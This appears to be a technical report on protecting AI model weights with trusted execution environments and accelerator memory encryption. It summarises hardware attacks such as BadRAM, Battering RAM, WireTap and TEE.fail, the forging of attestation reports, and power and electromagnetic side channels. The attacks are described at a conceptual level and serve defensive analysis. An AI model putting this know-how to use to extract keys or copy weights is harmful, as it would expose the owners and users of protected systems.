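**BadRAM** was the first of these attacks. A small chip on each memory module records the module's size, which the processor reads at start-up. If an attacker changes this record to make the module appear larger, two addresses can lead to the same place in memory. SEV-SNP's ownership table blocks the hypervisor from writing to the first address but not to the second. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) reports that the attack needs about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the module. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker with full control of the operating system may not need physical access if the module does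 not lock its record.

BadRAM let researchers forge attestation reports and insert backdoors into any protected virtual machine on AMD servers, according to Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024). On Intel's SGX and TDX, the attack revealed only patterns of memory writes, not the data, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. Intel already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and added a similar check through firmware updates, which the researchers confirmed were effective, according to SecurityWeek.

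**Battering RAM** (September 2025) gets around such checks with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. According to its designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the board behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The attack works on servers with DDR4, the older of the two current memory types. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the board's cost at under 50 euros. The university names data-center maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the attack, which leaves no trace. It let the researchers freely read and write SGX memory on Intel machines, and it also broke SEV-SNP.

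**WireTap**, published at about the same time, only observes memory traffic. Like SEV, SGX on servers uses deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can predict which few values a program might store can work out their ciphertexts and recognize them later. The researchers used this to extract the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. The measuring-equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the interposers in the two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* argues that WireTap revealed little new about SGX's limits but made a known kind of attack drastically cheaper. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000.

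**TEE.fail** (October 2025) extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and so to TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the interposer for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key behind both SGX and TDX attestation. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not on the memory wires.

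The weakness resulted partly from Intel's effort to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, SGX on PC processors did not use deterministic encryption, but Intel adopted it on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

### A GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation, although it did not break the GPU itself. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to sign a false TDX report that their software was running in a confidential virtual machine. They then passed off a genuine attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built on Phala's dstack software, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

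The attack worked because the customer relies on software inside the virtual machine to confirm which GPU is attached, and the processor's report is the only evidence that this software can be trusted. In the running example, the company's key server would accept both reports and send the key for the Llama weights to an unprotected machine. Revoking the stolen key would not recover any weights already copied.

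An attacker can extract a key from a secondhand Intel machine and use it to sign false attestation reports for any other Intel machine. A key server that trusts every genuine Intel processor will accept those reports, so the attacker does not need to open the provider's server.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption does not cover attacks with a physical interposer, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard catalog number for a security flaw. It recommended a memory-integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as added protection against redirected addresses. However, TEE.fail reads data without redirecting addresses, and it worked on fifth-generation Xeons. Intel's statement on that attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left the company's position unchanged.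 Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper for Nvidia listed among the company's main goals preventing interposers on "PCIe and DDR memory" from leaking data or code. Nvidia's GPU encrypts PCIe traffic, but the Intel or AMD processor encrypts the DDR memory, and Intel and AMD both disclaim protection against interposers there. A customer who reads only Nvidia's white paper would expect a protection that the complete system does not have. Chuang and colleagues describe no fix or change of policy from Nvidia.

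### What attestation does not prove

A valid attestation report does not rule out flaws in the software it identifies. The owner of the weights can only keep the list of accepted versions up to date, and the weights remain at risk if attackers find a bug before defenders do.

An ordinary attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. The certificate identifies a chip, but a remote verifier can't tell whether that chip is in a guarded data center or a garage. Several blockchain networks relied on the chip alone and let anyone join with a machine that passed attestation, so operators had both physical access and an incentive to cheat. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum ecosystem, processes millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month this way, and TEE.fail showed that an operator could extract its secrets and profit from them unnoticed.

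Since then, according to Chuang and colleagues, TEE deployments have begun to add checks on location. A verifier can request evidence that the hardware is in a particular cloud, or accept only individual processors that someone has confirmed to be in a secure place. Intel similarly suggests that a platform's owner can identify the certificates of the machines it controls. A list of approved processors would stop an outsider from using a key taken from another server, but someone has to vouch for the list, and in a rented data center that is usually the provider.

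### Is a guarded data center enough?

Intel and AMD assume that the data center handles physical security, which is partly reasonable. An attacker has to enter the building, install an interposer in the right server and, for TEE.fail, also control the server's operating system. Locked racks, vetted technicians and visitor logs make this hard for an outsider. Confidential mode remains useful against another tenant or a hacker who has broken into the hypervisor remotely, because neither can install an interposer.

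The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025). He grants that the attacks need physical access but replies, "that’s exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The provider employs the technicians, keeps the visitor logs and runs the host's operating system, so it already has all the access that TEE.fail requires. A government could also order it to use that access. Fear of losing customers may deter a provider from cheating, but less so if the attack leaves no trace.

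Schneier is right about customers whose main worry is the provider itself. Confidential computing was supposed to free them from having to trust the operator, but on current servers they still have to trust it not to install a $1,000 device. The remaining risk is probably acceptable for a hospital that already trusts a large cloud company but fears hackers and careless staff, provided that the hospital's key server accepts only processors known to be in that company's data centers. A developer whose weights cost tens of millions of dollars to train has more reason to worry, because the device costs almost nothing by comparison and a single successful attack is enough to steal the weights.

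The data-center argument fails when the model runs on the customer's own premises, as Gemini does on Dell's confidential servers. The GPU's on-package memory is hard to probe, but the weights first pass through the server's ordinary memory modules, where the customer can install an interposer undisturbed.

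## What does it cost an accelerator to encrypt its external memory?

An H100 can leave its memory unencrypted because the memory is in the same package as the chip. Most edge accelerators keep their data in separate memory chips on the circuit board, and a probe can reach the wires that connect them to the accelerator. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose owner can take the computer apart and tap the memory bus. The whole model crosses the bus every time it runs, so an unencrypted model is easy to copy.

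An accelerator with external memory needs memory protection wherever the chip is used. Google's first TPU was a data-center chip with external memory, and it would have needed the same protection as an accelerator in a car.

### One protected write and one protected read

Consider a chip that protects its memory in blocks of 64 bytes, much as Intel's original SGX did. Each block has an 8-byte counter, which serves as its version number, and an 8-byte MAC. To write a block, the chip goes through these steps:

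1. It finds the block's counter, either in an on-chip cache or in memory, and adds one.
2. It runs AES on the address and the new counter. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so the block takes four runs, each with its own address. The output is a one-time pad, a string of random-looking bits that the chip must never use twice.
3. It combines the data with the pad by exclusive-or, which gives the ciphertext.
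4. It computes the MAC from the ciphertext, the address and the counter, and stores all but the address in memory.
5. It updates the integrity tree that guards the counters, up to the root on the chip.

To read the block back, the chip does the following:

1. It requests the ciphertext, the MAC and the counter.
2. It checks the counter against the tree node above it, and that node against the next, until it reaches one that is already on the chip.
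3. It computes the pad from the address and the counter, ideally while the ciphertext is still on its way.
4. It recomputes the MAC and stops if the result differs from the stored one.
5. It combines the ciphertext with the pad, which restores the data.

The chip cannot start computing the pad until it has the counter. If the counter is in the cache, AES adds almost no delay. If not, the chip has to wait for the counter and perhaps several tree nodes.

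### Counting the extra traffic

A counter and a MAC together add 16 bytes to every 64-byte block, or 25%, before counting the tree. If each 64-byte tree node covers eight nodes below it, 16 GB of memory, or about 268 million blocks, needs eight levels of nodes between the counters and the root. With an empty cache, reading a single block would take 11 memory accesses: one each for the data, the MAC and the counter, and eight for the tree.

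Accelerators mostly read long runs of neighboring blocks, which share the same tree nodes, so the tree adds only about 2% more. Simulations give similar totals. In *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that SGX-style protection added 30% to the memory traffic of a server chip and 28.3% to that of an edge chip.

For the 14 GB Llama model, a 25% overhead adds 3.5 GB of memory traffic for each token in decode. Because memory speed limits decode, each token could take up to 25% longer. With one 8-byte MAC for every 4 KB and no counters in memory, the extra traffic would fall to 27 MB, or 0.2%. Such large blocks would be inefficient for a processor, because reading even 64 bytes would require fetching all 4 KB to check the MAC. They suit an accelerator better because it already reads data in large pieces called tiles.

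### Taking version numbers from the schedule

Larger blocks reduce the number of MACs, but the counters need a different solution. A processor has to store the counters because it cannot predict how often a program will write to an address. For a neural network, the compiler usually fixes the order of reads and writes before the first input arrives.

MGX, a design by researchers at Cornell University, uses this to calculate version numbers on the chip. Suppose an image-recognition network writes the output of each layer once per image. The version number for layer 5's output can then be the pair (12, 5) on the twelfth image and (13, 5) on the thirteenth. The weights don't change while the model runs, so they can all share one version number until someone loads a new model. The chip needs only a few registers to calculate these numbers. Because it doesn't store them in memory, it also doesn't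 need the tree that protected them.

Xuan and colleagues simulated this scheme and an SGX-style one on 13 neural networks. Their server chip resembled the first TPU, and their edge chip resembled the NPU in a Samsung Exynos 990 phone processor. The figures are averages relative to the same chip without protection:

| Scheme | Block size | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, edge chip | Extra memory energy, server chip | Extra memory energy, edge chip |
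|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style counters and tree | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| SGX-style counters and tree | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Using larger blocks reduces the slowdown about as much as calculating version numbers does. With 512-byte blocks, even the SGX-style scheme slows the chip less than MGX does with 64-byte blocks.

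The edge chip also loses no more speed than the server chip, which counts against the idea that memory encryption suits only the cloud. But the simulated server chip had only twice the memory bandwidth of the edge chip, 20 GB per second compared with 10, whereas an H100 has 3,350.

### An accelerator that never releases plaintext

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), the Cornell group's other design, calculates version numbers in a similar way and also removes the host processor from the trusted computing base. The host still plans the work and sends the instructions, but no instruction makes the accelerator output plaintext. One instruction imports encrypted weights, another imports an encrypted input, and a third exports the result, encrypted with a key shared only with the remote user.

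If a hostile host supplies the wrong version number for a read, the accelerator decrypts the data to nonsense, computes on it and encrypts the result. The host corrupts the result but learns nothing. It also cannot make the accelerator reuse a pad, because the accelerator chooses the version numbers for writes. A user who cares only about secrecy can therefore do without MACs. A processor's TEE needs MACs even for secrecy, because its programs are allowed to output plaintext and an attacker might alter one to output a secret.

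Hua and colleagues built an encryption-only version on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, by extending an open-source accelerator. Four image-recognition networks lost 0.2% to 3.1% of their speed. Most of the delay came from the encryption engines, and adding a fourth engine to the original three reduced the largest loss to 1.9%. Starting a session took 23.1 milliseconds, and loading the weights took 2.2 to 43.3 milliseconds, depending on the network. The FPGA could not attest its own configuration, so the prototype demonstrates speed and function but not the complete security design.

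In a simulation of a chip like the first TPU, the version with MACs increased memory traffic by 2.4% for inference, compared with 35.3% for Intel's earlier method. Inference took about 5% longer and training about 7% longer. The paper's text gives the average overhead as "1.05% for inference and 1.07% for training", but these must be ratios. The comparison table lists the overhead for VGG, an image-recognition network, as 1.05 in a row marked with a multiplication sign, and the text describes the same result as 5%. The same row lists 1.61 for a processor's TEE, which the text describes as more than 60%. Encryption without MACs accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points for inference, so leaving out the MACs saves little time on this chip.

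GuardNN's protection against side channels relies on the pattern of memory accesses being independent of the input. That is true of an image-recognition network that always does the same work. A language model, however, begins by looking up one row of a table for each token. If that table is in external memory, the addresses alone could reveal the prompt, even if the chip encrypts the rows. To prevent this, the user's device could do the lookup, or the chip could read the whole table each time. A mixture-of-experts model has a similar problem in later layers, because each token determines which experts the chip reads.

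### Version numbers for whole tensors

A phone's NPU usually shares its external memory with the main processor, so the two need a common form of protection. *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, keeps one version number for each tensor (a whole array of weights or activations) or part of a tensor. The program that directs the NPU runs in a processor enclave and stores these numbers there. An integrity tree still protects the small region of memory that holds the enclave's code and the version numbers. The rest of the memory has a MAC for each block but no tree.

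In simulations, a small NPU ran 10.0% faster on average with this method than with tree-based protection, and a large one ran 7.5% faster. With three NPUs, the gains rose to 13.3% and 8.7%, because the NPUs no longer competed for the cache that holds counters and tree nodes. These percentages compare two protected designs, so they do not measure how much protection slows an NPU.

TNPU encrypts most of the memory without counters. Its version numbers make it possible to detect a replayed tensor, but the encryption is still deterministic. GuardNN avoids this weakness, which is the same one that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited. Activations contain many zeros, so an observer on the memory bus could see when part of an array returns to zero.

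### Encrypting half of the weights

Zuo and colleagues' design, SEAL, encrypts less data than full encryption would. They simulated an Nvidia GTX 480, an older graphics card with six memory controllers, and gave each controller one AES engine that handled 8 GB per second. The six engines could process 48 GB per second, while the memory could deliver about 177 GB per second. Full encryption reduced the number of instructions the GPU completed per clock cycle by 30% to 38% on three image-recognition networks.

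SEAL ranks the weights in each layer by size and encrypts only the larger half, along with the activations that the chip multiplies by them. If those activations stayed readable, an attacker could work out the encrypted weights by comparing a layer's inputs with its outputs. SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the network's final layer. It also stores each encryption counter beside its data, so fetching the counter needs no separate memory access. With both changes, the performance loss was 5% to 7%.

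Zuo and colleagues tested the security by trying to copy the model themselves. They took the unencrypted weights, filled the gaps with random numbers and retrained the model with 45,000 images labeled by the target. A complete copy of the model had an accuracy of about 94%, and one trained without any of its weights about 75%. The attacker's model reached 80% accuracy when 20% of the weights were encrypted, and the exposed weights no longer helped when 40% or more were encrypted.

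This result covers only one attack on small image-recognition networks, so it does not prove that exposing half the weights is safe. A large language model may behave differently, and later attackers may find a better way to use the known weights. SEAL also has no MACs, so it does not detect tampering.

### Matching the MACs to the tiles

Even when access is predictable, the pieces a chip reads may not match the blocks its MACs cover. One layer may write its output in long, flat tiles, and the next may read the same data in square ones. To check the MACs, the chip then has to fetch the whole of every block that a square tile touches, including parts it does not need yet. In an example in *SecureLoop*, by Lee, Yan and colleagues, this doubles the traffic. The chip could instead recompute the MACs between layers for a new arrangement of blocks, but that also takes time and adds traffic.

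SecureLoop is a design tool that searches for a better schedule by including the delay and energy of encryption when it plans each layer, then calculating the best block size for the MACs, and finally adjusting neighboring layers together. Compared with an ordinary scheduler on the same protected chip, it made the work up to 33.2% faster and improved the energy-delay product, a common measure of efficiency, by up to 50.2%. These are the best cases from a mathematical model of the hardware, and they show the gain from better scheduling, not how fast an unprotected chip would be. Mengjia Yan, one of the tool's designers, argues in MIT EECS's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security* that cryptography can "significantly distort the design space" of efficient accelerators. Engineers should therefore choose a chip's layout and its protection together. Tong, Lee and colleagues have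 since worked on more precise models of the extra memory traffic.

The Xuan group's own design, the first of two from 2026, goes further and combines all the MACs of a layer into one tag. It divides the data into blocks that fit both the tiles one layer writes and the tiles the next layer reads. For example, if the first layer writes tiles 6 units wide, the next reads tiles 4 wide, and the two overlap by 2, then blocks 2 wide fit both. The chip computes a MAC for each block from its contents and position, then combines the MACs by exclusive-or to form the layer's tag. In the same simulation as before, the extra traffic fell to 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the edge chip, and the slowdown was too small to notice. The chip detects tampering only at the end of a layer or, if one tag covers the whole model, at the end of the run. This delay is safe as long as the chip withholds the answer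 until the check succeeds.

*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models the other 2026 design, Seculor, on a small chip with 168 arithmetic units. Seculor also uses one tag per layer and blocks that fit both sets of tiles. The paper reports an average improvement of 50.2% over a SecureLoop-style scheduler, with results of 21.3%, 48.6% and 80.8% for three image-recognition networks.

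Those figures may overstate the gain. In another of the paper's tests, with a larger on-chip buffer, Seculor reduced latency by at most 8.9% compared with that scheduler. The paper describes the larger figures both as reductions in latency and as reductions in latency overhead. If the second is right, Seculor halves the delay that protection adds, not the total running time. Seculor also requires the tiles to be known in advance, so a language model with prompts of varying length would need extra work while it runs.

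### One AES run for a whole block

The first of the 2026 designs also tries to save AES hardware, in a way that looks unsafe. A 64-byte block normally needs four pads, each from a separate AES run. Xuan and colleagues run AES once and make the four pads by combining the result with different mixtures of round keys, which AES derives from its main key. Their scheme uses ten round keys for AES-128, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mixtures. Area and power then stay almost constant as the required bandwidth grows.

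Each pad looks random on its own, as the paper argues, but the pads in a block are related. Let P be the AES result and A and B be two of the mixtures. If two 16-byte pieces of the block contain only zeros, their ciphertexts are P ⊕ A and P ⊕ B. An observer who XORs these ciphertexts gets A ⊕ B, because the random-looking P cancels out. Zeros are common in neural-network data, as the paper points out when it describes a similar attack on simpler schemes.

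The remainder is a mixture of round keys. In AES-128, any single round key is enough to reconstruct the main key, so an attacker who collected enough mixtures might recover it. Standard counter mode has no such relation between pads. The savings in AES hardware should therefore not count as proven, although the single tag per layer does not depend on them. Seculor uses ordinary AES-GCM.

### Silicon and power

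Hua and colleagues estimate that the first TPU would need 344 small AES engines to keep up with its memory. Each engine takes up 0.0031 square millimeters and uses 3.85 milliwatts, so together they take up 1.07 square millimeters and use 1.32 watts, or 0.3% of the chip's area and 1.8% of its power. That is only enough engines to run AES once on each piece of data, so the chip would need more if the same engines also had to compute the MACs.

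These percentages do not apply to a small chip. The number of engines depends on memory bandwidth, and the first TPU had only 34 GB per second, which is very little for a chip of 331 square millimeters that used 75 watts. An edge chip with 10 GB per second has 29% of that bandwidth, so it would need about 100 engines, which would take up 0.3 square millimeters and use 0.4 watts. The area is still modest, but 0.4 watts is a lot for a chip that runs on one or two watts.

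By the same calculation, an H100 encrypting memory traffic at 3,350 GB per second would need about 100 times as much encryption hardware as the first TPU. In the 28-nanometer process of Hua and colleagues' estimate, that hardware would occupy about 105 square millimeters and draw about 130 watts. A newer process would reduce both figures considerably, but a data-center GPU clearly saves a lot of chip area and power by trusting its on-package memory and leaving it unencrypted.

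SEAL's large slowdown for full encryption also depends on the number of engines. Zuo and colleagues call adding more "ruinously costly". Yet the smallest engine they list handles 6.6 GB per second in 1.1 square millimeters, so the simulated GPU would need 27 of them to match its memory bandwidth, taking up about 30 square millimeters. With Hua and colleagues' engines, it would need about 6. That much area might be acceptable on a large GPU, but hardly on a small edge chip.

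On a small chip, the designer has to choose between speed and area. Xuan and colleagues compare three kinds of AES engine:

| AES engine | Clock cycles per 16 bytes | Logic gates | Energy per 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 picojoules |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 picojoules |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 picojoules |

They prefer the parallel engine as a compromise, but the pipelined engine is better for a chip that needs the full speed. Matching its output would take 11 parallel engines, which would need about 101,000 gates and use more energy.

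*SecureLoop* gives the most discouraging figure for small chips. Three fast AES-GCM engines, one each for weights, inputs and outputs, would equal about 35% of the logic gates in Eyeriss, a low-power research accelerator. This is close to the worst case. Three of the slower engines that Seculor uses, including the circuits for the MACs, would take about 57,000 gates, or 5% of Eyeriss's total. But each would handle only about a tenth as much data per cycle, so the accelerator might have to wait for them. In Seculor's tests, doubling the memory bandwidth brought almost no speedup because the encryption engine had become the bottleneck.

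GuardNN's prototype supports the same conclusion: encryption can be fast and still take up a lot of chip area, which a report of speed alone leaves out. Each AES core added 8.2% to the FPGA design's logic cells, and the prototype needed three. Together with the small processor that manages the keys, they added about 27%, though the slowdown stayed below 3.1%.

Seculor's engine uses 277 picojoules to encrypt and authenticate 16 bytes, or about 0.17 watts at 10 GB per second. This is less than half the figure for Hua and colleagues' engines, which do not include a separate circuit for MACs.

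### A lighter cipher

AES-GCM needs two circuits, one for AES and one for the multiplication that produces the authentication tag. Ascon, a family of ciphers designed for small devices, encrypts and authenticates with a single, simpler circuit. The US standards agency NIST selected Ascon in 2023 and published the standard in 2025.

Ascon's main drawback for memory encryption is that it must mix each 16-byte piece of data into an internal state before it can process the next, so a chip cannot prepare all the pads while the data is on its way. It also does a fixed amount of work at the start and end of every message. The standard version applies its mixing step 56 times for a 64-byte block, or 14 times per 16 bytes, but averages about 8 per 16 bytes for a 4 KB tile. Ascon therefore suits an accelerator that reads large tiles in a known order better than a processor that jumps between small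 blocks. The accelerator could also process several tiles at once in separate engines.

Ascon might reduce area and power, which would help small chips most. It would still need version numbers, because it too must never encrypt two messages with the same key and starting value, and it would not reduce the traffic from MACs. GuardNN, SEAL, SecureLoop and both of the 2026 designs use AES, so none of their measurements shows how large the benefit would be.

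### What has reached products

None of these accelerator designs appears to have been used in a product. GuardNN ran on an FPGA, while the results for MGX, TNPU, SEAL, SecureLoop and the 2026 designs come from simulators or mathematical models. Most tests used image-recognition networks, and none measured a large language model during decode, when memory speed matters most.

Existing products use simpler methods. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that commercial TEEs protect NPUs in a coarse, fixed way, which reduces performance by 10% to 20%. Intel's original SGX used the full combination of counters, MACs and an integrity tree, but Intel dropped the counters and the tree when it raised the memory limit for servers.

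## Why does an edge device have less room for these costs?

Protection is harder on small devices because they have less memory, power and time to spare, and because their owners may be the people trying to copy the model. Some of these differences have been measured, but others rest only on argument. The percentage of speed lost does not explain the difficulty, since memory encryption slowed an edge chip no more than a server chip in Xuan and colleagues' simulations.

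### Memory

Confidential mode reserves 0.7 GB of a B200's 183 GB, or 0.4%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3-8B in *TZ-LLM* on an Orange Pi, a small circuit board with an Arm processor and an NPU. At one byte per weight, the model needed 8.4 GB of protected memory for its weights, key-value cache and working data. Phones have at most 24 GB, so the model would take up at least 35% of a phone's memory.

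Comparing 0.4% with 35% exaggerates the contrast, because the 0.7 GB is extra memory used for protection, whereas most of the 8.4 GB holds the model itself and would be needed without protection too. The same model would take up 4.6% of a B200's memory.

Protection mainly makes the phone's memory less flexible. TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each an unbroken stretch of physical memory, and existing systems usually set them aside when the device starts. A third of the phone's memory is then unavailable to ordinary apps, even when nobody is using the model. The system could release the memory after each answer, but it would then have to clear space, read the weights from storage and decrypt them again before the next one. On the test board, such a restart delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. A busy server rarely has this problem because it keeps the model loaded for one user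 after another.

### A fixed delay and the number of users

Asad and Grunseid's example server handled eight requests together, and protection added 2.28 milliseconds to each decode step. If that delay were the same at every batch size, each token would bear this share of it:

| Requests per step | Added time per token produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 milliseconds |
| 8 | 0.285 milliseconds |
| 256 | 0.009 milliseconds |

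A phone usually answers one person at a time, so it cannot spread the delay across several users. The table illustrates how batching spreads a fixed delay, but it does not predict how a phone would perform, because the 2.28 milliseconds come from a B200 and its serving software, and edge chips have different fixed delays. Batching helps the operator more than the user, who still waits the full 2.28 milliseconds longer for every token.

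Larger batches can increase the performance loss in the cloud. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200 GPUs and found no loss with one or eight simultaneous requests, but a 5.4% loss with 64 or 128, because the GPUs exchanged more encrypted data. An edge device with a single accelerator avoids that traffic.

A fixed delay also adds proportionally less time on a slow device than on a fast one. Suppose a phone's chip reads 50 GB per second from memory. It needs 160 milliseconds to read 8 GB of weights for one token, so another 2.28 milliseconds would add 1.4%. The same delay would add 46% to the running time of a small camera model that takes 5 milliseconds. The lack of batching therefore matters less for a large language model on a phone than for small, quick models.

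### Deadlines and shared accelerators

Models that run quickly often have to meet deadlines. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues found that detaching the Orange Pi's Rockchip NPU from a driver in one TrustZone world and attaching it to a driver in the other took 32 milliseconds. One switch would take up almost the whole interval between frames, and the NPU would also have to switch back.

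The NPU has to switch between the normal and secure worlds because every application on the device shares it. Ordinary apps use it to recognize objects and text or to improve photos, so the system assigns it to the normal world at start-up. By contrast, a customer who rents a confidential GPU normally gets the whole GPU. A phone maker could reserve the NPU for the secure world, but ordinary apps would then lose it. If the secure world went without the NPU, a language model there would run slowly, since the board's processor alone took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

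Memory encryption can also cause a device to miss a deadline. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, encrypting all memory traffic slowed matrix multiplication by 45% to 54%, which they call unacceptable for real-time devices such as self-driving cars. This result depends on fast graphics memory, which delivers data much faster than their AES engines can encrypt it. The DDR4 memory in their comparison delivers only 12.8 to 25.6 GB per second, which two to four of the same engines could match. The slowdown is therefore worst for powerful edge devices, such as a car's computer, and much smaller for less powerful boards.

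### Power and silicon

Two to four engines can still draw too much power for a small chip. Zuo and colleagues put a single engine's power at hundreds or thousands of milliwatts, and even Hua and colleagues' smaller engines would need about 400 milliwatts on an edge chip.

For a phone, the heat may matter more than the battery. An hour of continuous work at 0.4 watts uses 0.4 watt-hours, less than 3% of a 15 watt-hour battery. But a phone has no fan, and its chips slow down when they get too hot. This argument is based on circuit estimates, and no one has checked it by measuring the temperature or battery life of a protected phone.

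Extra silicon also arguably adds proportionally more to the price of an edge device. If protection added 20 cents to the price of a chip, a two-dollar microcontroller would cost 10% more, but the increase would be negligible for a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The GPU's cost is also spread across many users, while the circuits in a personal device are idle for most of the day. Meurisch (2021) points out in *The Trusted Edge* that cheap devices often lack even a hardware trust anchor, the protected key or circuit on which attestation depends, because of its cost and complexity.

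### Checking and updating a scattered fleet

A cloud operator can replace a faulty server or update a whole row of servers over a reliable network, but a company with 100,000 cameras or drones has to do the same for devices that may be offline or in someone else's hands. According to Meurisch, most attestation methods assume one verifier and one device and would not scale well to large groups. Timing-based checks like SAGE's are unsuitable for distant devices because network delays vary too much.

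*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a review by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes what managing such a fleet involves. Every device needs its own credentials, a list of approved software and model versions, and protection against being returned to an old version with known flaws. If an attacker breaks into a device, the company can revoke the device's credentials, which cuts it off from future updates and keys.

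False alarms are another problem. A cloud customer can move to another server if attestation fails, but wrongly shutting down a drone in flight or a heart monitor could do as much harm as an attack. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what a device may keep doing while nobody can verify it. These arguments are probably sound, but none comes with a measured overhead.

### When the owner is the attacker

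The owner of a phone or car may also be the attacker. They have unlimited time to open the device's case, can remove the manufacturer's software restrictions, and can buy several devices and ruin some of them. They may therefore start with both the physical access and the control of the operating system that TEE.fail required.

According to an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and others encrypt only the stored file, so an attacker can still copy the weights from memory while the model runs.

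An attacker who copies a model's weights can also calculate small changes to an image that make the model misread it, then use that image against every car or camera that runs the model. Oesch and colleagues suggest giving devices different models, but researchers have not yet shown that this protects a fleet, because an image that fools one model often fools others trained separately.

Zuo and colleagues consider memory encryption more important at the edge than in a data center because an edge device's owner can reach the memory wires. But many phones stack the memory on top of the processor, which makes the wires harder to reach than on an open board.

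TrustZone stops normal-world software from reading secure memory but does not encrypt that memory. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude physical attacks on memory and expect future hardware to deal with them.

### What power and electromagnetic measurements reveal

Even with full memory encryption, someone who holds the device could still measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions. These depend slightly on the numbers the chip processes, because its circuits draw current when they switch. An attacker can separate this small signal from the noise by repeating the same computation many times and averaging the measurements. Oesch and colleagues report that such methods can recover cryptographic keys or a model's weights when other attacks are blocked. They add that studies of edge devices have no common way to report how much of a model an attack recovers and how much effort it takes,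 so it is hard to say how exposed a particular chip is.

A TEE controls which software can read the data, so it does not stop these measurements. Memory encryption hides the data only until it enters the chip. The arithmetic units still have to multiply the decrypted weights, and the chip's access rules do not block their emissions. Confidential GPUs have the same weakness, but a data center keeps most people with measuring equipment away from them.

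Masking can reduce the leak by splitting each sensitive number into random parts and computing on the parts separately. The chip might split a weight of 7 into 3 and 4 for one run, and into 12 and −5 for the next, so no single measurement reveals the 7. Masking has to cover every step, including activation functions and memory transfers. Its overhead is among the largest of any protection an edge device might need. In the masked designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, the product of chip area and delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times as large as without masking.

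Processing the weights in a random order adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from the same kind of measurements. Oesch and colleagues also discuss regularly changing the weights while keeping the model's answers the same. Suppose one layer multiplies a positive input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3. If the chip changes the 2 to 10 and the 3 to 0.6, the output is still 6 times the input. An attacker who averages measurements across such changes would mix measurements of different values. However, this method is untested. It does not hide the signs of the weights, and rounding may change the answers.

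### From microcontrollers to workstations

The word "edge" covers devices with very different means:

| Class | Memory for a model | Protection available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, as in a sensor | Often a few hundred kilobytes | Sometimes secure start-up or a small TEE | Often no hardware trust anchor |
| Phone | At most 24 GB, shared with all apps | TrustZone; protected virtual machines on some Android phones | Limited memory and a shared NPU |
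| Embedded board, as in a camera or drone | Often several gigabytes | TrustZone, or the security features of an FPGA | Exposed memory wires and emissions |
| On-site workstation or server | Tens of gigabytes or more on the GPU | Confidential virtual machine and confidential GPU | Physical access by the customer |

A microcontroller may be able to keep a tiny model entirely in on-chip memory, which removes the need to encrypt external memory. Its model may also be worth less to a thief. The hardest cases are phones and boards that run valuable models too large for on-chip memory.

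Phone makers are starting to add protection for the user's data. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduces Google's AISeal, a protected virtual machine that keeps personal data separate from Android even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Several services share the virtual machine, which saves memory and battery power. It can already hold a searchable database of personal information, but running AI models inside it depends on future integration work. AISeal is meant to protect the user from malicious software, not to protect a model from the user.

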